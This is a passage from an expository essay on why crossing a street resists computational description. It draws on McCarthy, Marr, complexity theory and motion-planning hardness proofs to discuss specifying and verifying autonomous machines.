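# Why Street Crossing Resists Computational Description, and What That Means for Specifying and Verifying Autonomous Machines

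## Street crossing as a computational problem

A computational description of a task states it as a function, specifying which inputs it takes and which outputs count as correct. Adding up a bill and sorting a list of names can both be described this way. Crossing a street is much harder to describe, even though people do it several times a day while thinking about something else. Developers of driverless cars and delivery robots meet this problem early, because they cannot check that a machine behaves correctly near a road without some definition of correct behaviour.

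In one ordinary crossing, the street is 7 m wide, with a lane in each direction and no signals. The walker moves at 1.4 m/s and needs 5 seconds to get from kerb to kerb. A car approaching at 50 km/h covers about 69 m in that time. If the car is further away than that and keeps its speed, the walker reaches the far side first. At 60 km/h, the car covers about 83 m in the same 5 seconds. A walker moving at 1 m/s needs 7 seconds, during which the 50 km/h car covers about 97 m.

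Even when every number is known, a walker who waits for every car closer than 69 m turns down many safe crossings. The walker spends the first 2.5 seconds in the near lane, so a far-lane car that starts less than about 35 m away passes before the walker reaches the centre line (ignoring the car's length and any safety margin the walker wants). The dangerous starting distances are therefore roughly 35 m to 69 m for a far-lane car and zero to 35 m for a near-lane car.

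Crossing a street is easy to do but awkward to describe, and researchers respond to this in four ways. Some hold that the task as usually described is intractable, and they can point to hardness proofs for motion among moving obstacles. Others think people solve a simpler problem, as many models of pedestrian decisions assume. A third group expects formal rules to be enough if the machine stays within a limited domain. A fourth argues that machines should learn the behaviour from examples because people know more than they can tell (Polanyi's paradox).

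### McCarthy's four versions

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, discussed street crossing in a note of less than a page, *Crossing the street and concurrent action* (1982). He thought it might make a good toy problem because several things happen at once, one can describe them at different levels of detail, and some actions end in disaster. He then sketched four ways to formalize it.

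McCarthy began by treating the pedestrian and the cars as concurrent processes, or programs running side by side. The theory of such processes mainly concerned synchronization, and he saw at once that no master program synchronizes a street. He suggested instead that one program runs without observing the other, while the second observes the first well enough to keep out of its way. This omits the fact that drivers also watch and brake, and a pedestrian who counts on this may step into a 50 m gap. When each side is watching the other, neither can treat the other's motion as given.

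The simplest of the four has one rule: if a car is coming, wait one unit of time and check again; otherwise, cross. This would be easy to program if "coming" were clearly defined. On a straight road, a car 500 m away is coming, but at 50 km/h it takes 36 seconds to arrive, and the walker needs only 5 to cross. Taken literally, the rule would keep the walker at the kerb of a moderately busy road all day. It also doesn't cover what to do after the first step, when a car might pull out of a side street.

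McCarthy's reasoning model replaces the rule with the goal of crossing and the constraint of not getting run over. A starting time that will get the walker run over is not an acceptable solution, so the one-rule program can be checked against this constraint. McCarthy added that a model of this type "can compile" into the one-rule program if there is no additional complication. In the running example, somebody would work out once, in advance, that a start is safe when the nearest car is more than 5 seconds away, then replace "is coming" in the rule with "is less than 5 seconds away". After that, the walker can apply this single test at the kerb instead of reasoning.

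The proviso about complications matters most here, because ice, a pushchair or a third lane changes the 5 seconds, and someone then has to redo the reasoning and compile a new rule. The compiled rule doesn't include the conditions under which it holds, so a walker who has only the rule can't tell when it no longer applies.

The constraint itself is also a problem because it concerns what *will* happen. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, a narrator spots an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, sees no traffic, and starts to cross. Halfway over, the narrator is flattened by a cargo door that has fallen from an airliner at 33,000 feet. Russell and Norvig argue that crossing was not irrational, because rationality maximizes expected performance, and nobody can design an agent that always does what turns out best without knowing the future. So the constraint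 has to become something like "don't start when the risk, given what the walker has perceived, is too high." Someone then has to choose the risk threshold, which McCarthy's sketch does not supply.

His last version adds conditions for knowing whether a car is coming. He gave them a single line, but they may be the largest omission of all. If a van is parked at the kerb in the running example, the walker sees only the nearest 30 m of road. Seeing no car then guarantees only about 2 seconds, less than half of what the crossing takes. Russell and Norvig discuss a similar case, an agent that doesn't look both ways and so has no evidence of the truck approaching it. The agent is still irrational by their definition, because crossing on so little information is too risky and looking first improves the expected result. With the van there, though, the walker has to edge out past it to look, which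 is itself somewhat dangerous.

### Task, algorithm and machine

McCarthy's rule and McCarthy's constraint differ in kind, and the standard account of the difference comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) separated three levels at which one can understand an information-processing device, with a supermarket cash register as his example. The top level covers what the register computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level covers a representation, such as Arabic numerals, and an algorithm, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device, which might be gears,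 transistors or a child with a pencil.

The four expectations don't quite define addition uniquely, although Marr wrote that they do. A till that cubed the prices, added the cubes and took the cube root would also meet all four, but it would charge about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. So even for a cash register, a short and sensible list of requirements allows a method of charging that no shopper wants.

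It is hard to write even a list of conditions like Marr's for street crossing. The list might start with "if the road is empty, go" and continue with "adding a vehicle to the scene never turns a wait into a go". The second condition is false, though it looks as solid as Marr's condition about the order of the goods. A bus that pulls up and blocks the lane turns a wait into a go, and pedestrians often take advantage of this.

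The levels are only loosely related. Van Rooij and Baggio (2021), in *Theory Before the Test*, restate the top level as a mapping *f* from input states to output states, and borrow an example of two multiplying machines. One works digit by digit and the other by repeated addition. Both compute the same function, but the second takes twice as long to compute 24 × *N* as 12 × *N*. Similarly, a crossing robot could divide the car's distance by its speed and compare the result with 5 seconds, or it could simulate the next 5 seconds in small steps and look for a collision. If both methods use the same model of the street, they give the same answers but require different amounts of computation. A robot that only checked whether the car had passed a lamp post 69 m away would be computing a different function. It would agree with the other two as long as every driver kept to 50 km/h, but at 60 km/h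 it would send people out about a second too late.

Marr complained that researchers in artificial intelligence had for far too long accepted a program that did a task as a theory of that task. As a result, they often could not tell whether a program would handle a particular case without running it, which can be dangerous when the program controls a machine crossing a street.

A *specification* is a statement of what a machine must and must not do, precise enough to check the machine against. *Verification* means showing, by proof or by testing, that the machine meets its specification. A specification usually fixes less than Marr's top level does. For example, "Never be in the road when a vehicle is less than one second away" permits many behaviours, including staying on the kerb for ever, so a robot that never moves would pass verification. Adding "start within two minutes of arriving"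 rules out that robot, but on a busy enough road no robot could meet both requirements.

### How hard is hard?

The other terms concern the work an algorithm has to do. Complexity theorists count the steps, or units of memory, an algorithm needs as a function of the input size *n*. They normally use the worst case, which is the largest count over all inputs of that size. A problem is usually called feasible if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial, such as *n*² or *n*³. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* traces this convention to 1965 papers by Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds. A problem is *intractable* if it is solvable in principle, but only with time or memory that grows too fast with *n*.

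The table below assumes a million steps a second. The figures come from a 1979 textbook by Michael Garey and David Johnson, via the University of British Columbia's *Understanding Time Complexity*. The last row repeats the 2ⁿ case at a billion steps a second, the speed that Memorial University's *Worst-Case Time Complexity* uses for the same exercise.

| Steps needed | *n* = 10 | *n* = 30 | *n* = 60 |
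|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 0.00001 s | 0.00003 s | 0.00006 s |
| *n*² | 0.0001 s | 0.0009 s | 0.0036 s |
| *n*³ | 0.001 s | 0.027 s | 0.216 s |
| 2ⁿ | 0.001 s | 17.9 minutes | 366 centuries |
| 3ⁿ | 0.059 s | 6.5 years | 1.3 × 10¹³ centuries |
| 2ⁿ, machine 1,000 times faster | under 0.001 s | 1 s | about 37 years |

The class P contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, whether or not anyone can find them quickly. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, compares them to jigsaws, which may take days to assemble but only a glance to check. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, a theorist gives a fast translation that turns every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one with the same answer. A fast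 algorithm for the new problem would then also solve the old one quickly, and therefore every problem in NP. A problem is *PSPACE-hard* if it is at least as hard as everything in PSPACE, a larger class that contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take.

Theorists believe that P is smaller than NP and NP smaller than PSPACE, but nobody has proved either. Hardness results are therefore conditional. For example, an NP-hard problem has no fast general algorithm unless P = NP.

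A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the right answer for every input, however long it runs and whether or not P equals NP. The classic example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program answers it correctly for all programs.

Worst-case results can make a problem look harder than it usually is. Certain questions about the computer game Tetris are NP-hard, for instance, but Mole points out that this reveals little about playing the game, because the proof relies on sequences of blocks built to encode logic puzzles, while a player gets random ones. Many hard problems also become easy when some quantity in them stays small. Checking a set of sentences for consistency may be unfeasible in general, but it is simple for a set small enough to hold in working memory. The convention that polynomial-time algorithms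 are feasible can also make a problem look too easy, since an algorithm that needs *n*¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as feasible.

### Too long to write, too slow to run

People who call street crossing "too complex to compute" may mean that the description of the task is too long to write down, or that the description is short but the algorithm that carries it out is too slow. These problems are independent and need different remedies, since a faster processor can't supply a rule missing from the description.

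The long description of the walker's behaviour could be a table. Russell and Norvig call the mapping from everything an agent has perceived to its next action the agent function, and note that its table would be infinite without a limit on the length of the history. If the walker is limited to ten glances, half a second apart, and each glance is reduced to twenty yes-or-no facts (such as whether a car is in the near lane, the driver is looking at the walker, or the road is wet), there are about a million possible glances and about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of ten, each with its own row.

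A huge table can have a short description. McCarthy's rule, with "coming" made precise, fills in all 10⁶⁰ rows in one sentence. The relevant measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the size of the smallest program that prints the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from the complexity of running times. But the rule gets some rows wrong, such as those where a police officer waves the walker on, an ambulance is audible but not yet visible, or a driver has stopped and is flashing the headlights while a motorcycle overtakes on the outside. A few more sentences will cover these exceptions if they follow a pattern. Otherwise, the description grows with each exception, and there is no general method for finding the length of the shortest possible description.

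The slow algorithm needs only a short description: reach the other kerb without any vehicle touching you, whatever the drivers do. If each of the *n* drivers in view will either brake or not, a planner that tests a proposed crossing against every combination has 2ⁿ cases to check. At one microsecond per case, it can handle 22 drivers in 5 seconds, and a machine a thousand times faster can handle 32.

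But a problem isn't necessarily hard just because one method of solving it is slow. If the drivers ignore one another, a fixed plan fails only when some single driver hits the walker, so the planner can test each driver's two options separately. Thirty drivers then take 60 tests instead of about a billion, one for each combination of options. This shortcut fails when drivers react to each other, as when one brakes and the next swerves around it, but a cleverer one may exist. Mathematicians have found unexpectedly fast methods before. In 2004, for example, Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published the first known polynomial-time method that determines with certainty whether any given number is prime. Showing that a crossing problem is intractable requires a hardness proof, which covers only the problem as its author stated it.

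### Turing's traffic light and Moravec's paradox

The worry about long descriptions is older than McCarthy's note. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) considered an objection to thinking machines that he called the argument from informality of behaviour. One might have a rule to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both appear together. Perhaps it is safest to stop, but that decision may well cause some further difficulty later. Turing agreed that it appears impossible to provide rules of conduct for every eventuality, even just those arising from traffic lights.

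Turing did not accept the objectors' conclusion that people cannot be machines. By *rules of conduct* he meant precepts a person can be conscious of and act on, such as "stop if you see red lights". By *laws of behaviour* he meant laws of nature as applied to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". To show that a person is not a machine, the objectors would have to show that no complete set of laws of behaviour exists, and the lack of complete rules of conduct doesn't show this.

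The distinction applies well to a robot at the kerb. Its program and hardware together are a complete law of its behaviour, and its makers have every line of the code. They may still lack a rule of conduct stating what the robot ought to do when both lights are on, because the law doesn't supply one.

Observing a system's behavior from outside may not reveal the law it follows either. Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Van Rooij and Baggio argue that in psychology, too, a record of inputs and outputs fits many different functions, unless the capacity is so trivial that one can observe or sample its whole range of inputs.

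In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. His *The Universal Robot* (1991) describes the shock of discovering this in the early 1970s, when laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and arms to their computers. Programs for pure reasoning did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec's explanation was that evolution has refined perception and movement for a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people find the older skills easy and underrate them. Street crossing fits this pattern because it is mostly perception and movement.

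In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, but researchers mostly discuss those on which people and machines differ. Tasks easy for both, like judging the brightness of an image, don't interest them, and tasks hard for both, like predicting stock prices, give them little to report. If those two groups are left out, the remaining tasks will look like a paradox whether or not there is one. Computer vision was a favourite illustration until object recognition improved sharply around 2012. By Narayanan's account, the main ideas behind that advance dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but researchers had not been using graphics chips to run them. That history counts against treating Moravec's observation as evidence that crossing a street is intractable. He recorded how hard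 it was for people to build certain machines with the computers of their day, which doesn't measure the length of a description or the growth of a running time.

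## The view that the task is intractable as usually described

A hardness proof covers one precisely defined problem, and theorists have defined several that resemble crossing a street. These problems differ in how many parts the moving body has, whether the obstacles move, who can react to whom, and how much each party can see. A small change in any of these can turn a problem that a cheap computer solves immediately into one that no known algorithm solves in reasonable time.

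### One body among obstacles

The oldest result concerns movement among fixed obstacles rather than traffic. In 1979 John Reif studied whether a body made of several polyhedra (solids with flat faces), linked by ball-and-socket joints, can get from one position to another among fixed polyhedral obstacles, and he proved the problem PSPACE-hard. Steven LaValle describes the proof in *Lower bounds for motion planning*, part of a textbook on planning. A body with many dangling parts has to move through a system of tunnels, and its movements imitate the steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. John Canny later showed that the problem is also in PSPACE, which makes it PSPACE-complete, or as hard as any problem in the class and no harder.

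The difficulty comes from the joints. Each independent way a body can move is called a degree of freedom, and Reif's 1979 proof depends on their number growing with the size of the problem. If that number is fixed, polynomial-time algorithms exist. A walker on a flat road, treated as an upright disc, has only two degrees of freedom, so the proof doesn't show that the walker's problem is hard.

Moving obstacles can make motion planning hard again. In *Motion Planning in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Reif and Sharir (1994) considered obstacles that follow known paths and do not react to the body. They proved the problem PSPACE-hard even for a single disc with a maximum speed, moving in three dimensions among rotating obstacles. Earlier proofs made the body's motion simulate a computer and stored the computer's memory in the positions of many joints. A disc has no joints, so Reif and Sharir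 stored the memory in the time, written in binary, at which the disc returns to its home position. Rotating shutters then send the disc down one of several tubes according to the digits. At the end of the tube, a ring-shaped "delay box" holds the disc just long enough for it to get home at the time that encodes the memory's next contents.

No street contains such machinery. The delay box also needs obstacles whose speeds can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and Reif and Sharir left open whether the problem stays PSPACE-hard at more modest speeds. They also worked out some easy cases, the easiest of which is close to the running example. In that case, the body can move only along a fixed line, and convex polygons (such as cars seen from above) cross the line at constant velocities. The algorithm takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps, where *n* is the number of edges of the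 obstacles.

The algorithm tracks every position the walker could have reached by now. Suppose a car 4.5 m long is approaching in the near lane at 50 km/h from 50 m away. For 3.6 seconds, the reachable stretch grows from the kerb at 1.4 m/s, until it is about 5 m long. The car then takes a third of a second to pass, and the algorithm deletes everything in the near lane. This leaves the kerb, for a walker who waited, and the stretch from the centre line to the 5 m mark, for one who set off at once. Both pieces start growing again, and the front one reaches the far kerb after 5 seconds. Each extra car adds or removes a few pieces, so doubling the number of cars only slightly more than doubles the computation.

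The problem is harder if the walker may leave the line, perhaps to cut diagonally behind one car and ahead of the next. Canny and Reif proved in *New Lower Bound Techniques for Robot Motion Planning Problems* (1987) that planning a route in the plane is NP-hard for a point with a maximum speed, among polygons that move at constant velocities without rotating. Of all the motion-planning results, this is the closest to a pedestrian in traffic. The point can pass each obstacle on either side, so *n* obstacles can allow as many as 2ⁿ kinds of route, and the proof encodes information in which kind the point takes. In *Motion planning among time dependent obstacles* (1988), Sutner and Maass replaced the plane with a network that changes over time and showed that deciding whether a path through it exists is PSPACE-complete.

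### Cars that make room for each other

In those problems the obstacles keep to their paths whatever the body does. Dasler and Mount (2015), in *On the Complexity of an Unregulated Traffic Crossing*, let every vehicle adjust its speed. Each of their *n* vehicles is a line segment that moves forward along a straight horizontal or vertical lane, at any speed from zero up to a shared limit. It has a start position, a goal position, a start time and a deadline. A planner with complete information sets the speeds, and every driver obeys. The problem is to decide whether some choice of speeds gets every vehicle to its goal on time without a collision.

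Even so, the problem is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP). The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard puzzle, into this problem. A 3-SAT puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". The task is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause true.

In the translation, nearly every vehicle has one unit of time to spare before its deadline. Normally a driver could spread this delay over the whole trip by going slowly. Dasler and Mount prevent this by placing vehicles across each other's paths so that a vehicle must either set off at once or wait exactly one unit at the start, and these two options stand for true and false. Where vehicles cross, the timing of one pair forces the timing of the other, so a truth value can travel through the junction. Each clause has a further group of vehicles that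 collide exactly when all three parts of the clause are false. All the vehicles can therefore get through on time exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and their number grows only in proportion to the number of variables and clauses. Checking a proposed solution is quick, because the solution only has to state which vehicle of each crossing pair goes first.

Dasler and Mount trace the hardness to chains of delays. A northbound car that waits for an eastbound one may then block another eastbound car, making it wait and perhaps delay others in turn. In the restricted version they solve, the vertical cars all move at one fixed speed, and only the horizontal cars' movements need planning. The horizontal cars then can't affect one another, except by queuing in the same lane. Each one drives at full speed until a crossing vehicle would block it, stops until the way is clear, and carries on. Computing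 these movements takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps, multiplied by the number of horizontal lanes.

The restriction is like giving a major highway priority over a side road. It also matches McCarthy's suggestion that one program run without observing the other, which keeps out of its way. A walker on the 7 m street who expects no driver to brake is like a car on the side road. A zebra crossing reverses the priority, so drivers plan around the walker. The hard version is a junction with no signs, signals or right of way, where anyone may make room for anyone else. Priority rules therefore help prevent accidents and also considerably reduce the computation everyone has to do, as long as people follow them.

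The difficulty depends on how much delay is allowed. Dasler and Mount also put their vehicles on a grid, with time in whole steps, and asked how small the longest delay can be. This is NP-hard in general, and the proof uses instances where the question is whether a longest delay of five steps is enough. But when the question is whether one step is enough, each vehicle either waits once or doesn't. Every possible collision involves two vehicles, so the problem is a case of 2-SAT, in which each condition concerns at most two yes-or-no choices, and it can be solved in polynomial time.

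### Planning without seeing everything

Dasler and Mount's planner has information about every vehicle, but a parked van can hide some of them from a walker. The standard model of decisions with uncertain results is the *Markov decision process*, which has a list of states (who is where, and how fast they are going), a list of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward or penalty for each step. Polynomial-time algorithms can find the policy with the best expected total when the decision maker always sees the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the problem is PSPACE-complete when states are partly hidden.

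Polynomial here means polynomial in the number of states, which can run into millions on an ordinary street. When states are hidden, the best action also depends on everything the walker has seen so far. Suppose a crossing takes ten steps, and at each step the walker either sees a car or doesn't, then walks or waits. A policy has to cover 2,046 histories, and each extra step roughly doubles that number.

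Adding a driver who also sees only part of the scene makes the problem much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) lists a 2002 result by Bernstein and colleagues on agents who share one goal but act on separate observations. Even with only two agents, and fewer steps than there are states, finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard. NEXP is like NP, except that checking a solution may take exponential time.

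A lone walker can find the best action for each of the 2,046 histories separately, working back from the last step. With two agents, the value of the walker's action depends on the driver's policy for every history the driver might have had, so neither agent can find its best actions one history at a time. Each agent has about 10⁶¹⁶ possible policies, and a brute-force search would have to check every pair of policies.

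NEXP provably contains problems outside P, so the two-agent problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. Madani and colleagues proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) that even the one-agent problem is undecidable without a limit on the number of steps, though real crossings do not go on for ever.

### From slow algorithms to wrong theories

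When a problem turns out to be NP-hard, an engineer looks for another method, but a psychologist who has proposed that people solve it has a reason to doubt the proposal.

Many accounts of rational action describe what people compute in terms of logic, probability theory or decision theory. On these accounts, a walker who sees a car slow down might look for the most probable explanation of everything in view, then choose the action with the highest expected value. Finding the most probable explanation in an arbitrary network of causes and effects is NP-hard. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (2014), van Rooij, Wright and colleagues argue that people can't be computing such functions. People exercise most everyday capacities in seconds or less, while an algorithm for an NP-hard function takes astronomically long on all but the smallest inputs.

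The general principle, which Iris van Rooij defended in 2008 as the *tractable cognition thesis*, is that a theory of a mental capacity has to describe a function that people could compute with a realistic amount of time and memory. This applies even to theories at Marr's computational level, before anybody has proposed an algorithm.

Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, who favour rational accounts, answer that people can behave *as if* they performed the calculation without performing it, just as a bird flies without knowing aerodynamics. Van Rooij and colleagues consider five things that "as if" could mean. If the brain gets the answer by some physical process other than computation, it does something that no known physical system does. Researchers have claimed that soap bubbles and folding proteins solve NP-hard problems quickly, but the claims did not hold up. If the calculation is unconscious,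 or spread over many neurons, it is still an algorithm, and NP-hardness covers all algorithms. If evolution or learning worked out the answers in advance, the brain must store an answer for every situation, including those nobody has met before, and evolution has had very little time to prepare answers for situations involving cars.

That leaves heuristics and approximation, which are much the most popular answers.

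### Why "people use heuristics" is not a repair

In this debate, a heuristic is a fast procedure that gives the wrong output for at least some inputs. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, object that a theorist can't hold both that people compute a function *f* and that they do so with a heuristic *H*. The running example shows why, even though its *f* is easy to compute. Let *f* be the exact judgement of whether it is safe to set off now, and let *H* be "go if every car is more than 69 m away". A far-lane car 20 m away will have passed before the walker reaches the centre line, so *f* gives "go" and *H* gives "wait". Testing people on this scene can confirm one theory only by refuting the other. If people wait, they are computing whatever function *H* computes, and the theorist should say so.

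Unless P = NP, any fast heuristic *H* for an NP-hard function *f* gives wrong answers on infinitely many inputs. If there were only finitely many errors, a programmer could store the right answers to those inputs in a table, look there first, and use *H* for everything else. This would be a fast exact algorithm for *f*, which can exist only if P = NP.

A toolbox of heuristics, like the one the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer proposes, has a similar problem. Even if at least one tool gives the right answer for each input, something still has to pick that answer out from the wrong ones. A fast way of picking it would make the whole toolbox a fast exact algorithm.

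Even if *H* errs on infinitely many scenes, those errors might all lie in scenes with more than a thousand cars. Van Rooij and colleagues accept this, but say that the theorist must then state and justify the restriction to relevant scenes. The theory is now about a different function *f*′, which is *f* limited to those scenes, and *H* may compute *f*′ exactly.

Dasler and Mount's own heuristic shows how a simple rule can work well when traffic is restricted. When two vehicles are about to reach a grid point together, the rule gives one priority based on their directions, the position of the point and whether the time is odd or even. For some arrangements of traffic, the longest delay is far greater than necessary, and there is no limit to how much greater it can be. But in steady traffic spread evenly over the lanes, no scheduler can guarantee a lower long-run rate of delay.

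Verifying a robot raises a similar problem, even though its heuristic doesn't have to explain anybody's mind. If the specification requires an NP-hard *f* and the maker installs a fast *H*, the robot violates its specification on infinitely many inputs. The maker then has to restrict the specification to the inputs on which *H* is right, or show that the errors do no harm.

Lowering the standard for an answer often doesn't make a problem tractable. As far as anyone knows, SAT, which is like 3-SAT but allows clauses of any length, stays intractable even if the answer only has to be right more often than a coin toss. The related problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible also stays intractable if the goal is only to satisfy some chosen number of them. But 2-SAT is easy, even though the answer must be right every time, because it limits what can go into the puzzle.

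### Approximation and small parameters

An approximation method is a heuristic with a guaranteed limit on its error, but that guarantee can be as hard to get as the exact answer. Suppose a crossing plan consists of 20 half-second steps, each marked "walk" or "wait", and some fast method always produces a plan that differs from the best one in at most two steps. Only 211 plans are that close to any given plan: the plan itself, 20 with one change, and 190 with two. A planner that could quickly recognize the best of the 211 would have the exact answer. This search remains feasible for longer plans because the number of neighbours grows only polynomially. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that for any NP-hard function whose best nearby answer can be recognized quickly, no fast method can stay within a fixed distance of the right answer unless P = NP. They show that a well-known theory of how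 people fit their beliefs together has this property, and say that many other NP-hard functions do too.

This proof concerns plans that *look* like the best plan. An approximation could also be a plan that looks quite different but is nearly as good, or a method that has a high probability of finding the best plan exactly. Van Rooij and colleagues cite hardness results for these kinds of approximation too. For example, approximating a probability in an arbitrary network of causes and effects is NP-hard, as is computing it exactly. They allow that some intractable functions may have fast approximations, but think these are exceptions and that anyone who relies on one should prove it exists.

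The kind of closeness a method guarantees also matters at the kerb. Changing a single step of a safe plan may put the walker in front of a car. A plan to wait for the next gap may differ from the best plan in most of its steps and take only a few seconds longer.

To repair an intractable description, van Rooij and colleagues recommend finding out which part of the input makes it intractable. Some NP-hard functions have algorithms that take about *g*(*k*) × *n*ᶜ steps, where *n* is the size of the whole input, *k* is some quantity in the input, and *c* is a constant. Such a function is called *fixed-parameter tractable*. *g* may grow very quickly, but the algorithm can still be practical for large *n* as long as *k* stays small. For example, suppose a scene has 100 vehicles, but only 4 drivers might react to the walker. A planner that tests all 2⁴ combinations of reactions against every vehicle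 makes 1,600 checks. If all 100 drivers might react, there are about 10³⁰ combinations.

Van Rooij proposed in 2008 that human cognition is limited to functions of this kind, a looser limit than polynomial time. A theorist who takes this route has to choose bounds that fit people's actual circumstances, then prove that the restricted function is tractable. Van Rooij and colleagues reinterpret the bird example in the same way. Birds can't cope with a storm whose winds shift in arbitrarily complex ways, so an explanation of how they fly has to include the range of winds in which they can fly.

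Stenseke extends the argument from cognition to morality. The proposed *moral tractability thesis* holds, among other things, that a moral theory meant to guide action should not require computations that the agent can't carry out. Finding the best combination of *n* possible actions by comparing them all requires checking 2ⁿ combinations, which would be hard for a driver to do in the last second before a crash. From similar results on planning, causal inference, strategy, logic and learning, Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This conclusion applies to machines that must get every case right. A car could still follow a rule such as "stop for anyone on the crossing", and people could still argue about whether the rule is good enough.

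### Few cars, and an unproved assumption

All these results concern families of inputs that grow without limit. For any finite set of street scenes, a table of answers would solve the problem, and the classes P and NP do not apply. The proofs also depend on very odd scenes that no pedestrian has ever met, such as forty cars whose deadlines encode a logic puzzle. LaValle remarks in *Complexity of Motion Planning* that lower bounds usually come from "bizarre" examples that the person who first stated the problem had not considered.

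The objection that a real crossing has few cars is strong, but it doesn't settle the matter. A bound on the input helps only if the running time under that bound is short. As LaValle also points out, the general motion-planning problem is formally in P once it is limited to at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ dimensions, but this is of no practical use. Reif and Sharir have a polynomial-time algorithm for a point among any fixed number *k* of moving polygons, but *k* appears in the exponent of its running-time bound, which is on the order of *k* × *n*²ᵏ⁺⁴ steps, where *n* counts the corners and edges of the obstacles. For three rectangular cars, *n* is 24 and the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps, or two days at a billion steps a second. Actual scenes may need far fewer steps, but someone has to show that they do.

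There is good evidence that many of them do. *Guaranteeing Safety in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* sets out conditions under which a safe path always exists, even if the planner detects the obstacles only as it goes along. Under suitable restrictions, an algorithm solves the problem in low-order polynomial time. It controlled a simulated robot through more than ten machine-weeks of tests, with well over a million obstacles, and took a fraction of a second to run.

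Other planners instead give up the guarantee that they will report when no path exists. Kavraki and LaValle, in *Motion Planning*, describe methods that sample possible positions, test each one for collisions, and join neighbouring ones into a network of paths. These methods solve many problems that exact algorithms can't handle in practice. They eventually find a path if there is one, but otherwise they may search for ever. If the search reaches a set time limit, a robot at the kerb can wait for the next gap, but a robot already in the middle of the road can't do so as easily.

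The other weakness is the assumption that P differs from NP. If they are equal, every NP-complete problem here has a polynomial-time algorithm, including Dasler and Mount's junction problem, though the PSPACE-hard problems might still lack one. LaValle therefore doesn't call a problem intractable merely because it is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard. Defenders can answer that nearly all theorists expect P and NP to differ, and that even if they are equal, the resulting algorithms might all have enormous exponents. They can also cite the result of Bernstein and colleagues, which doesn't depend on whether P equals NP, but it is a worst-case result and so is still open to the objection about few cars and odd scenes.

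The defenders' best reply is that a successful planner doesn't count against them. They claim that people can't be solving the problem in its general form, and each fast algorithm works by restricting that form. This is a fair point, but it defends the view partly by narrowing its claim. If the walker goes straight across and the cars' movements are known, the usual description is already tractable and doesn't need revising. The view is persuasive when drivers react, vehicles are out of sight, and each party has to guess what the other has seen, which is also when crossing is dangerous.

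Anyone who thinks people handle such situations by computing something simpler still has to say what they compute. In most pedestrian models, that computation is gap acceptance, in which the walker judges only whether the interval before the next vehicle is long enough.

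## The view that people solve a simpler problem

A walker who only judges gaps in traffic has far less to work out than the planners in the hardness proofs, and can wait for the next gap if this one is too short. People who hold this view think walkers never solve the hard problem that theorists pose, which is to produce a complete plan in advance, with a guarantee. Walkers instead act on a few visual cues, correct as they go, and rely on the street for some of what a planner would have to compute.

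The kerb, for example, makes waiting safe nearly all the time. An island in the middle of the 7 m street would turn one crossing of 5 seconds into two of 2.5 seconds. The walker could then ignore the far lane until reaching the island, and would need to check at most the 35 m that a car covers in 2.5 seconds at 50 km/h. At a zebra crossing, the driver does much of the judging instead of the walker.

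### Sensing along the way

Goldin and Wegner (2002), in *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation*, imagine a car that has to drive itself from work to home. If the car had to receive all its inputs before setting off, it would need a map showing every pothole and even every grain of sand, because tiny differences can change its course. It would also need the weather and the movements of every pedestrian and driver it will meet. Goldin and Wegner consider it impossible to supply those movements in advance, and say that anyone who assumes otherwise is committed to fatalism. With a camera, though, the car can drive home by steering in response to each image as it comes in. A recording of the road could not replace the camera, because what the camera films depends on how the car has steered so far.

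The walker on the 7 m street benefits in the same way from looking again at the centre line. By then, the walker only has to judge whether a car in the far lane is less than 35 m away, whereas crossing with eyes shut after the first step would require being right about the next 5 seconds.

Goldin and Wegner's example does not show their much larger conclusion, that interactive computation can solve problems no Turing machine can. The car without a camera lacks information, and no computer could make up for that. Once the images arrive, an ordinary program can map everything the camera has recorded so far to the next turn of the wheel. Russell and Norvig call this kind of mapping an agent function. The example does support the narrower claim that a driver can get home, and a walker can get across a street, without solving the whole problem in advance.

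It also assumes that the walker still has time to correct a mistake. Looking again helps very little when the walker is in the far lane and a car is one second away. So the cues the walker uses before the first step have to be fairly good.

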